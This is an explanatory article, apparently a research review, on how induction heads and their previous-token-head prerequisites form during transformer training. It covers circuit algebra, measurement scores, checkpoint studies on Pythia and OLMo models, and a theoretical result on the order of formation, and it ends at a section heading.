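# Induction heads and their prerequisites: in what order the parts form, and what moves or blocks the transition

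## What is an induction head, and what does it need in order to work?

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If token B follows token A in a text and A appears again, the induction head raises the model's estimate that B comes next. This works even if A and B never appeared together in the training data, so an induction head works more like a small algorithm than a stored list of common phrases. Researchers have found induction heads in transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models), from two-layer toy models to ones with 13 billion parameters. They usually form early in training, over a short period.

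Most induction heads depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. This dependence alone doesn't show that the previous-token head has to form first, though people often conclude that it must, and they may be right. Understanding why the dependence isn't enough requires a fairly exact picture of what the two heads do.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, then converts these scores to probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Training makes many small updates to the model's weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss on a batch of text. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints,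 during training and can run the same test on a series of them to see roughly when a part of the model formed.

Inside a transformer, every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the effect of layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

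where h′ is the stream after the attention step. Each layer adds to the stream, and later layers can read whatever earlier ones added. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, works on one position at a time, so only the attention heads move information between positions.

A head has four weight matrices. From the stream x at each position it computes a query q = W_Q·x, a key k = W_K·x and a value v = W_V·x. Position i then gives position j the attention weight

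A(i, j) = softmax over j of q(i)·k(j) / √d

where d is the size of the head, j cannot lie after i, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by the fourth matrix, W_O, and adds it to the stream at position i. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this splits cleanly into two jobs. Queries and keys settle where the head looks, while values and the output matrix settle what it moves. One can hold either job fixed and study the other.

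An attention head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds or thousands. So a position can hold several facts at once in different subspaces, and the induction circuit relies on this. For instance, one subspace can hold the position's own token while another holds something about its neighbour.

### One sequence, position by position

Take the text "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs" and treat each word as one token. A model that has learned induction should now favour "Dursley".

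| Position | Token | Label added by the previous-token head | Match with the query "Mrs" at position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | no |
| 2 | Dursley | preceded by "Mrs" | yes |
| 3 | saw | preceded by "Dursley" | no |
| 4 | Mrs | preceded by "saw" | no |

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that earlier token's identity to the current position. The residual stream at position 2 then encodes both the current token, "Dursley", and the previous one, "Mrs".

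In the second layer, the induction head works at position 4, where the model has to predict the next token. It forms its query from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys from the labels, not the tokens themselves. Only position 2 carries the label "preceded by Mrs", so nearly all the attention goes there. The head then takes its value from the other subspace at position 2, which holds "Dursley", and its output raises the logit of "Dursley".

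The head does not attend to position 1, although it also contains "Mrs". It attends to the token after the earlier "Mrs", which is the one it needs to copy. Elhage and colleagues found that when no label matched, their induction heads attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

The wiring between the two heads is called K-composition, because the later head builds its keys (K) from the earlier head's output. The algebra is short. Let e(j) be the embedding of the token at position j, that is, the vector with which its stream begins. Let P be the matrix by which the previous-token head copies. If that head attends perfectly to the position before, the stream after the first layer is about e(j) + P·e(j−1). Write M for W_Qᵀ·W_K of the second head. Leaving aside the terms that involve the label at position i itself, the raw attention score from i to j is

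e(i)ᵀ·M·e(j) + e(i)ᵀ·M·P·e(j−1)

The left-hand term compares the current token with the token at j, and the right-hand term compares it with the token before j. An induction head needs the right-hand term to be large exactly when the current token is the same as the token before j.

In an ordinary one-layer transformer the right-hand term doesn't exist. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give this as the reason why induction heads need two layers: a single head scores a pair of positions from the tokens at those positions, and has no access to the token before either of them. (They did get induction in one layer by changing the architecture so that each key blends in the key of the previous position.)

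### Five computations

It helps to divide the circuit into the steps that must each work. Researchers can treat any step or group of steps as a subcircuit, which they measure or supply separately.

1. Attend to the previous token, whatever it is.
2. Copy that token's identity forward into the current position.
3. Read from the right subspaces, with the query taken from the current token and the key from the label.
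4. Match query to key, so that the score is high for identical tokens and low for all others.
5. Copy the value to the output, so that the attended token's logit goes up.

The previous-token head has requirements of its own. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, found that the previous-token heads in a 127-million-parameter model rely on a constant vector that the bottom-layer MLP writes at every position. If a head's query and key are both constant, its attention can depend only on distance, which is what attending one step back requires. When the researchers set that MLP's output to zero, the best previous-token head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03, where 1 means that all its attention goes one step back. When they replaced the output with its average over text, which leaves only the constant, the head scored 1.00. The details of this mechanism are specific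 to models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, as this one does, and other schemes may work differently.

The later head must read from the right subspaces, a requirement that is easy to overlook because examining either head alone won't reveal whether it is met. If the previous-token head writes perfect labels into one part of the residual stream but the later head builds its keys from another, the circuit does nothing.

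Researchers have mostly studied the matching step. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, say that earlier work often assumed the final copying step was easy, and they treat it as a separate subcircuit.

Fittschen and colleagues came close to testing whether the list is complete by writing a circuit by hand into a randomly initialised model. The circuit included heads that copy the current token, the constant, two previous-token heads and four induction heads. Before any training, the four induction heads put between 74 and 81 per cent of their attention on the correct token. This result covers the first four computations in one architecture, but it provides little evidence about the fifth because it measures where a head attends, not how it affects the logits.

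In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described an experiment on trained two-layer models. His group replaced the heads' real attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65 per cent, and letting the rule match two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. At least in those models, the textbook description covers nearly everything the previous-token head does but leaves out a fair amount of what induction heads do.

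Each part of the circuit can involve several heads, so "the previous-token head" is often shorthand for a function they share. In a two-layer model trained on a small labelling task, Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads, each of which alone was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were many-to-many.

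### How researchers measure the parts

The previous-token score of a head is its average attention to the position just before the current one. For a text of T tokens:

previous-token score = 1/(T−1) · Σ A(i, i−1), for i from 2 to T

Olsson and colleagues computed it on ordinary text. Fittschen and colleagues used random tokens.

For induction, the standard test is a sequence of n random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Random tokens matter here because no stored knowledge about which words go together can help. A token at position i in the second half first appeared at i−n, and the token that followed it then stands at i−n+1. The prefix-matching score is the average attention to that place, which Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write in this form:

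prefix-matching score = 1/n · Σ A(i, i−n+1), for i from n+1 to 2n

Test sequences and cut-offs vary between groups. Aoyama and colleagues normally use n = 50, Fittschen and colleagues use 128, and Olsson and colleagues used a 25-token sequence four times over. Fittschen and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3 and as a previous-token head if it scores above 0.5, where chance is about 0.008. Which kind of head "appeared" first can depend on these choices, because two scores that rise together will cross unequal thresholds at different times.

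Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, prefix matching and copying, and score each separately. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much a head's output favours the token it attends to. A high prefix-matching score does not guarantee copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads with good prefix matching but negative copying scores. These heads are not induction heads by their definition.

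The in-context learning score describes the whole model:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token, averaged over many texts

The score is negative when the model predicts better with more preceding text, and a more negative score means the model gets more out of the context. The formula isn't specific to induction, so anything that improves predictions of late tokens more than early ones will lower the score.

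These measures don't all change at the same moment. Aoyama and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at naming B after a second A rises slightly later than the prefix-matching score of its best head. This makes sense because accuracy counts B as correct only when it is the model's top choice, so it doesn't change when B climbs from last place to second. To estimate when induction heads emerge, they fit connected straight segments to the prefix-matching curve and take the first bend as the emergence point. The precision of any such estimate depends on how often the model is saved. Their runs have 30 checkpoints over a billion tokens, spaced more closely near the start, and changes between two neighbouring checkpoints look simultaneous.

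### The discovery, 2021 and 2022

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first described the circuit in December 2021, after analyzing transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copied tokens to places where they seemed plausible, using fixed statistics about which tokens follow which. In the two-layer model, several second-layer heads took their keys from a single first-layer head that attended mostly to the previous token. These induction heads could continue random sequences that no table of word statistics would cover, and Elhage and colleagues described them as "totally reliant on a previous token head". They later corrected one diagram after finding a bug in their software. The corrected diagram keeps the link to the previous-token head but shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several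 tokens.

In March 2022 Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, several changes occurred together in a narrow window, which they put at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in some heads. The benefit models got from context grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Loss also fell visibly faster for a stretch, which left a bump in the loss curve, the only place where the curve was not convex. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

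In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model got much better across the transition at finishing the name "Dursleys", which recurs in the passage. As expected from the circuit in the table above, it got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

This is weak evidence about order, though. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for the large models, at doubling intervals, and they trained each model once. They also raised the possibility that the window is when a model learns to compose layers at all, with induction heads as one result among several. If so, the induction circuit's parts needn't form in any particular order.

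### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

To call the previous-token head a prerequisite can mean any of these:

- Functional dependence: the finished circuit stops working if someone removes the part.
- Earlier appearance: the part reaches working strength earlier in training than the rest.
- Developmental necessity: training could not have produced the circuit without the part.

There is good evidence that induction heads need previous-token heads in order to work. When Fittschen and colleagues zeroed both previous-token heads in their trained model, the prefix-matching score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) covers larger open models and measures how often the model's first choice correctly continues a repeated random pattern. Removing 8 or 9 previous-token heads cut this rate from 4.05 per cent to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1 per cent to zero in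 OLMo 1B, while removing the same number of random heads did not lower it.

The comparison is weaker in a third model, OLMoE. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance without the part to performance with it. The previous-token heads in OLMoE score 0.94 (performance falls from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent), but random heads score 0.73, so much of the damage may come from removing heads of any kind. Performance before removal is also low in all three models.

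In the ablations in their main results, Olsson and colleagues deleted a head's output but held every later head's attention pattern at its original value. A previous-token head contributes to induction by shaping a later head's attention pattern, so this kind of deletion leaves that contribution in place. Testing whether induction depends on the previous-token head requires a full deletion that lets later attention patterns change.

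Training checkpoints are needed to tell whether previous-token heads form before induction heads, because the dependence of one on the other doesn't settle the order. In two Pythia models, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that previous-token attention jumps first and induction follows in the same window. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which uses small models on a synthetic task, reports that the previous-token and induction scores rise together as the loss drops, even though the induction heads sit one layer above the previous-token heads and depend on them.

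Developmental necessity is the hardest to establish, because it concerns a training run that didn't happen. Deleting a head from a finished model can't show what the model would have learned without it. Singh and colleagues built tools to test this by clamping chosen activations, which means holding them at set values throughout training, and observing what the rest of the network learns. The order in which the parts form is weak evidence by comparison. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) raises the possibility that previous-token information is useful for reasons other than copying from context. If so, a previous-token head could form early for those other reasons, and its early formation would not be evidence that induction requires it.

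A toy calculation shows that the three claims do not always hold together. Let a be the strength of the previous-token head, b the strength of the matching step, and a·b the circuit's output. Training pushes the output towards 1 by gradient descent on ½(1 − ab)². Then a grows at the rate b(1 − ab) and b grows at the rate a(1 − ab), so each part learns quickly only once the other has some strength. Two of the three cases below also have a spare route, c, that can do the same job as a, which makes the output (a + c)·b.

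| Set-up | Which reaches half its final strength first? | Output if a is deleted after training | Output if a stays at zero throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spare; a starts at 0.1, b at 0.2 | b | 0 | 0, since b never moves |
| Spare learns ten times slower than a; a starts at 0.4, b at 0.1, c at 0.01 | a | about 0.07 | reaches 1, but later |
| Spare learns ten times faster than a; a starts at 0.1, b and c at 0 | a | about 0.86 | 0, since nothing moves |

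In the top row, b matures before a, even though the circuit depends completely on a both while it forms and once it is finished. This is possible because b can grow as long as a is not zero. In the middle row, a comes first and the finished circuit collapses without it, but training would have found the spare route if a had never been available. In the bottom row, a comes first and nothing can start without it, but the finished circuit hardly needs it. So none of the three claims implies either of the others. Spare routes are also plausible, since Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads doing overlapping work in a model with only two layers.

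## Which part appears first when training is followed checkpoint by checkpoint?

In the training runs with the most closely spaced checkpoints, attention to the previous token rises shortly before induction does. This fits the usual claim that the previous-token head forms first and conflicts with a theoretical result in which it forms last. However, previous-token heads keep getting stronger while induction heads form, and only a few runs show the order clearly.

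### Pythia between steps 512 and 1000

Pythia is a family of open language models with 154 released checkpoints for each model size, starting from the random initial weights. Aoyama and colleagues judged it the only available family with checkpoints early enough to observe induction heads forming. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li Hengyu of the University of Tokyo tested 22 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

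For the first half-billion tokens, the scores stayed near 0.01. The main previous-token head in each model scored 0.37 at step 512, after 1.1 billion tokens, and 0.95 at step 1000, after 2.1 billion. Induction followed within the same window, which Li puts at 1 to 4 billion tokens, along with the K-composition between the two kinds of head and the models' ability to predict the second copy of a random sequence better than the first.

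This is probably the best evidence for the usual order in models of ordinary design, but it is still thin. Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1000, a gap of about a billion tokens in which most of the rise in previous-token attention happened. The rise was well under way by step 512 and nearly complete by step 1000. The checkpoints can't show whether induction began at step 550 or step 950, or how strong the previous-token head was when it did.

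Li found the main previous-token head in the finished model, traced it back through earlier checkpoints, and checked whether it could have been identified in advance. Pythia encodes position by rotating queries and keys. In the finished models, the strongest previous-token heads depend on the direction of these rotations more than most heads do, which leaves a signature in their weights. At step 512, the future previous-token head ranked in the bottom 4 per cent of its model's heads for this signature, although it already gave more than a third of its attention to the previous token. By step 1000 it ranked in roughly the top tenth. Because the signature appeared along with the behaviour, it could not have been used to predict it. Li concluded that checkpoints alone can't establish what is necessary, and then trained small models under constraints.

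### Thirty heads against three

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Xu tested each model at eight to ten checkpoints, on 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again later.

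The measure is selectivity, a head's attention to the target position divided by its average attention to other positions. With about 250 other positions in view, a selectivity of 50 means roughly a sixth of the head's attention goes to the target. The table gives the first tested checkpoint at which each model reached three of Xu's milestones.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
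| 3 induction heads with selectivity of at least 50 | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| 30 previous-token heads with selectivity of at least 30 | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
| Half of all heads attend mostly to the first token | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

OLMo 1B reached the induction milestone long before the previous-token milestone, but it may not be a counterexample. The previous-token milestone requires 30 heads and the induction milestone only three, while a circuit may need only one previous-token head. The two counts may also overlap, since some heads in OLMo and OLMoE pass both tests in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*.

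The result also depends on requiring three induction heads. By 10 billion tokens, two of the three induction heads in the finished OLMo had already passed the threshold. If Xu had required five, the order would have flipped, because OLMo never had five at any tested checkpoint. The OLMo result does show that three induction heads can form without thirty previous-token heads. To learn which kind came first, we would need to know when the first usable previous-token head appeared.

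OLMo's public checkpoints may start too late to show which part appears first. The first one Xu tested is at 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues put the earliest OLMo checkpoint at 4 billion tokens and think it probably falls after the transition. If they are right, Xu's dates show when the heads multiplied after the circuit had formed.

The checkpoints for the other two models are too sparse to separate the milestones. In Pythia 1B, Xu measured at 1.1 billion tokens and next at 6.3 billion, skipping the window in which Li saw both kinds of head form. In a separate calibration at step 1000, the strongest induction head already had a selectivity of 125, which gives some support to Li's timing. OLMoE had passed both milestones by its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. Each model also comes from a single training run, and Xu found that the heads in the induction circuit keep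 changing long after the circuit forms.

The last row of the table covers attention sinks, heads that send most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. One might expect sinks to form before induction heads, since the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to the start of the text when nothing matched.

But sinks became common much later. In OLMo 1B, their share of all heads rose from 7 per cent at 117 billion tokens to 70 per cent at 264 billion, more than ten times as many tokens as the induction milestone took. In OLMoE the gap was about twentyfold. So induction doesn't need sinks to be widespread. It is harder to say whether the first sinks also came later, because sinks already made up 3.5 per cent of OLMoE's heads at its first checkpoint and 11 per cent of Pythia 1B's at the checkpoint where it reached the induction milestone.

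### A small model in five stages

Small models take little storage and compute, so researchers can save checkpoints often and repeat the training several times. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. Training ran for about 50,000 updates, each on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text.

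They divided the run into stages by tracking the local learning coefficient rather than the head scores. This coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Halving the permitted rise in loss shrinks the volume of acceptable nearby weights by a factor of about 2^λ. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, λ equals d/2, and it is lower if the weights can move in some directions with little effect on the loss. A stage ends where the estimated coefficient briefly stops changing. The researchers looked for changes inside the model only after they had identified the stages.

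| Stage | Updates | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predictions come close to bigram statistics (which token tends to follow which) |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position; previous-token attention begins to rise in some first-layer heads |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token scores climb in two first-layer heads |
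| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Those scores keep climbing; prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads; the model gets much more out of context |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Previous-token attention starts to rise in LM2 and continues rising in LM3, before prefix matching rises in LM4. LM3 lasts about 200 million tokens, so a stage of that length could begin and end between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1000, which are about five times that far apart.

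The wiring between the heads may start even earlier. Hoogland and colleagues measured K-composition by the size of the term M·P from the circuit's algebra, relative to its two factors:

K-composition score = ‖M·P‖ / (‖M‖·‖P‖)

As before, M belongs to the later head and P to the earlier one. The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. This score began to rise during LM2 for the future induction circuit. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that the rise started at about step 2,000 and steepened from about step 8,500. They also found that the heads' weights began to matter slightly more for predicting repeated pairs from about step 2,000, well before most of the change in prefix matching.

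So in this model the later head seems to begin reading from the right subspace before either attention pattern is mature. The result is suggestive, but a high score shows only that the later head reads what the earlier one writes, not that it can match identical tokens. Heads outside the induction circuit also compose with one another. And in Li's Pythia models, K-composition stayed at its starting level for the first half-billion tokens, then rose in the same window as the attention scores.

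A different test of the same small model makes the order less clear. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, removed heads one at a time at many points in training and measured how much the loss rose. By this measure, the two previous-token heads stood out from other heads during LM4, when the induction heads were forming. Their attention pattern came first, but they became important to the model's predictions at about the same time as the heads that use their output, as expected if induction is their most valuable use.

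The two induction heads also form at different times. Wang and colleagues removed each in turn and measured how much the model still benefited from context. One head matured several thousand updates before the other, a gap longer than all of LM3, so dating "the induction head" requires specifying which one. The later head contributes more on code, punctuation and special characters.

Results differ on whether this order holds across random seeds. Hoogland and colleagues trained five runs with different initial weights and batch orders and found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five. Wang and colleagues trained three runs besides the original and report that some had no LM3, the stage they define by a fall in the coefficient. All four of their runs still ended with previous-token and induction heads (one of each in two runs, two of each in the other two), so the heads can form without this fall.

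*Embryology of a Language Model* uses the same four runs, so it isn't an independent replication. It reports small differences in the stage boundaries between seeds, and different heads do the same job in different runs. The comparison across Hoogland and colleagues' five seeds uses loss and coefficient curves, so the detailed order of the head scores in the table is still based on one run.

### What the model learns before either head

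Bigram prediction appears well before induction. By the end of LM1, Hoogland and colleagues' model was within 0.3 nats of the best possible score for a predictor that sees only the current token. During this stage it got better at predicting pairs such as "strugg" and "le". During LM2 it improved on longer fixed sequences, such as the three tokens that make up "Linux". It did not improve at completing "Dursley" from earlier mentions until LM3 and LM4.

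The model probably learns single-token frequencies even earlier. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so across all positions it gives common tokens too little probability and rare ones too much. It can correct this without using the preceding text.

This order could simply reflect how hard bigram statistics and induction are to learn. Bigram statistics need only the embedding and the output matrix, whereas induction needs two attention heads in series. As in the toy calculation with a and b, each factor in a product learns slowly while the others are small. If every factor starts at 0.1, each one's gradient is proportional to 0.1 with two factors and to 0.00001 with six. Real weights don't all start this small, but the longer chain still tends to learn more slowly at first. Bigrams also provide a training signal at nearly every position, while induction helps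 only where something repeats.

The model's overall development fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues describe the two-layer model as behaving first like a model with no attention layers and then like a model with one. It starts to behave differently from a one-layer model at around LM3.

Some evidence suggests that induction heads can form without bigram learning. In Li's small-scale experiments, they formed even though the rule for which token follows which changed with every sequence, leaving no lasting bigram statistics to learn. The finished circuit doesn't seem to need bigrams either, since the heads that Fittschen and colleagues wrote by hand into an untrained model could already find the right token to copy. Bigram learning may still speed up induction on natural text, for example by giving tokens more useful embeddings, or slow it down by leaving less error for induction to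 correct. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the order of the stages.

One way to find out would be to withhold some of the training data for a limited period and measure the later effect. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. Removing an example hurt performance most during the stage in which the paper's method had given that example the most influence. The same example could also help at one stage and hurt at another. Learning about a dog helped the network with sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but made sparrows harder when it had to separate mammals from birds. A similar test on a language model could withhold or scramble bigram information early in training and measure how much this delays induction, if at all.

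Positional information is much more likely to be a real prerequisite. In the two-layer model, a first-layer head receives only token embeddings and positions. Without position, it can't distinguish the token just before from an identical token further back, so it can't be a previous-token head. Hoogland and colleagues found that removing positional information barely affected the loss throughout LM1 but began to matter at the start of LM2. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94 per cent of the variation among the position embeddings, which they think makes it easier to attend to recent tokens. Other models may not need this step, since in Pythia the rotation of queries and keys supplies relative position from the start.

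The previous-token heads may also form early because they have another use, and if so, their forming early is only weak evidence that induction needs them. Predicting the third token of "Linux" requires information about the first two, and a head that looks one step back from the second can supply the first. Hoogland and colleagues point out that previous-token heads may be involved when LM2 learns common sequences. Wang and colleagues report that at step 8,500, the heads that would later become previous-token heads and induction heads were all helping to predict short common sequences, and that they had taken on other roles by the end of training.

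Something similar may happen in larger models. In Pythia 1B, Xu measured the effective number of directions in which a head's output varied across the test sequences. For the head that became the strongest induction head, this number had risen from about 3 to 27 after half a billion training tokens, while the head still showed no preference for the induction target. Xu warns that the measure picks up specialised computation in general, so it doesn't show what the head was doing at that point.

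### How the same scores can give either order

Which part seems to come first can depend on the cut-off, checkpoints and heads chosen. Here are invented scores for three heads. P attends to the previous token early on but later stops, Q ends up as the main previous-token head, and I is the induction head.

| Step | P, previous-token score | Q, previous-token score | I, prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
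| 500 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1,500 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Say that a kind of head has appeared once any head of that kind reaches the cut-off. Four reasonable ways of reading the table give these dates:

| Reading | Previous-token head appears | Induction head appears |
|---|---|---|
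| All heads and checkpoints, cut-off 0.3 for both | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| The same, but with a cut-off of 0.5 for previous-token heads | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Cut-off 0.3, with checkpoints only at 500, 2,000 and 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Cut-off 0.3, following only the heads that score highest at the end | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The first reading puts the previous-token head first, and the other three reverse the order. The second uses the cut-offs that Fittschen and colleagues chose for finished models, where they don't cause this problem. The third misses P because P rises and falls between two saved checkpoints. The fourth excludes P because it isn't a previous-token head by the end of training.

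At step 2,000, P and Q each score below 0.3, but their scores add up to 0.53. An induction head that reads from both could already be receiving much of the input it needs, and counting heads one by one would not show this.

Real data have the same problems. The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B had a selectivity of 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at Xu's next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. With a cut-off of 3, the head appears at the earlier checkpoint, and with Xu's cut-off of 50, at the later one. The lower cut-off is defensible because when Xu measured selectivity for randomly chosen targets at several checkpoints, 99 per cent of the values were below about 2.

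The definition of a score can also matter. Hoogland and colleagues describe their prefix-matching score as the attention that the second A pays to the first A, rather than to B. As described, the score would pick out heads that detect repeated tokens, which could form at a different time than induction heads. This is probably a mistake in the description, because Wang and colleagues classified the same two heads as induction heads using a test based on attention to B.

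It is safer to date a head's appearance by an interval, from the last checkpoint below the cut-off to the first one above it, and to claim an order only if the intervals don't overlap. In Li's two Pythia models, a cut-off of 0.3 puts the previous-token head's appearance by step 512, before the main rise in induction. A cut-off of 0.5 puts it between steps 512 and 1000, and induction may have started in the same interval.

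## Why does some theory predict that the previous-token head comes last?

On natural text, the checkpoint evidence leans towards previous-token attention rising before induction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves the reverse order for a small mathematical model, which learns to copy, then to match, and only then to attend to the previous token. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because this model has no use for previous-token attention except induction, and the theorem describes weights, whereas checkpoint studies mostly measure attention.

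### A task that three numbers can solve

Each input in their task has N items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The model has to produce that item's label. With N = 3, the input might be "cat 4 dog 7 fox 2 dog" and the answer 7. The actual items and labels are random vectors, drawn afresh for every sequence, so memorising pairs doesn't help. The loss is the squared distance between the output at the final position and the correct label.

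The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each head uses one matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, and copies what it attends to without changing it. Each layer writes its output to a separate part of the residual stream, so the second head can always read the first head's output from the same place. If the vectors have length D, the model has 28D² weights.

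Muşat and colleagues prove that very little of this matters. They start all the weights at zero, use the exact average gradient over the data, and assume that rotating the item, label or position vectors leaves their distribution unchanged. The gradient then only ever points along 19 directions, so 19 numbers describe the whole of training. When they trained the full model, three of these numbers grew much larger than the rest:

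- p, previous-token attention: how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- m, matching: how strongly the final item attends to positions into which the first layer has copied that same item.
- c, copying: how strongly the output layer passes on what the second head retrieves.

The paper calls them α, β and γ. Training only these three, with the other 16 fixed at zero, gave very similar curves, and the induction head formed slightly sooner.

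The theorem applies to this three-number model and also assumes that the input vectors are orthogonal and have length one, and that the final item always comes from the last pair. A number "emerges" when it first passes 1/2. Muşat and colleagues prove that c emerges first, then m, then p. The time c takes to emerge grows in proportion to N, while the times for m and p grow in proportion to N².

### Why previous-token attention has to wait

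An untrained attention head spreads its attention evenly. At the final position, the second head therefore retrieves the average of all 2N items and labels, and the correct label makes up 1/(2N) of that average. Passing the average on with strength c gives a loss of

1 − c/N + c²/(2N)

The loss falls as soon as c rises above zero, and the initial gradient on c is 1/N. The best value is c = 1, which lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.95 when there are ten pairs. Changing c alone predicts the label poorly, but it works without the other two parts.

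Matching can't start before copying does. While c is zero, it makes no difference to the loss where the second head looks.

Once c is positive, matching also needs to know which item came before each label, and the untrained first layer already supplies a little of this. A position can only attend to earlier positions, so the first layer fills each one with an even mixture of everything before it. Here is how much of the final item each position holds when N = 3. (As in the proof, no position attends to itself.)

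| Final item | Label 1 | Item 2 | Label 2 | Item 3 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |

The correct label always holds the largest share of the final item, so raising m shifts attention towards that label even though the first layer has learned nothing. When the final item comes from the last pair, as the theorem assumes, the correct label is the only position that holds any of that item, with a share of 1/(2N − 1). With c close to 1, m then starts to grow at a rate of 1/(2N²). The rate is this low because each layer dilutes the signal by a factor of roughly N.

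Previous-token attention gets no such start. While m is zero, the second head doesn't use what the first layer has copied, so sharpening the first layer's attention can't lower the loss. The paper's equations make this explicit:

dp/dt = m · (2N − 2)/(e^p + 2N − 2) · dm/dt

The fraction is always below one, so p grows more slowly than m while m is below 1. Therefore m must reach 1/2 first. Very early in training, c grows in proportion to t, m in proportion to t², and p in proportion to t⁴.

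Setting m to zero removes matching altogether, but the previous token still gets some attention when p is zero, because a softmax spreads attention evenly over equal scores. In the toy calculation, b likewise matured first because a was small but not zero. Matching does depend on previous-token information in this model, but it needs very little of it to start developing.

### Ten pairs against a hundred

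Solving the equations numerically gives the approximate times below. The unit is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

| Event | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (c) passes 1/2 | 7 | 70 |
| Matching (m) passes 1/2 | 105 | 9,700 |
| Previous-token attention (p) passes 1/2 | 180 | 17,200 |
| The last label gives half its attention to its item | 250 | 25,000 |

With ten times as many pairs, copying takes ten times as long and the other two take nearly a hundred times as long. Muşat and colleagues used a learning rate of 100 when they checked the emergence times themselves. At that rate, 17,200 units would be 172 updates.

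For that check they lowered the cut-off for m and p to 0.1, to make the gap between them easier to see. The choice matters because, when N is large, p takes about 4.3 times as long as m to reach 0.1, but only about 1.8 times as long to reach 1/2.

The paper is inconsistent about how fast p grows in the final stage. In its short proof sketch, the rate falls below the order of 1/N², but the full proof shows that it stays above roughly 1/(8N²). The N² result for p depends on the full proof.

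### Weights and attention give opposite orders

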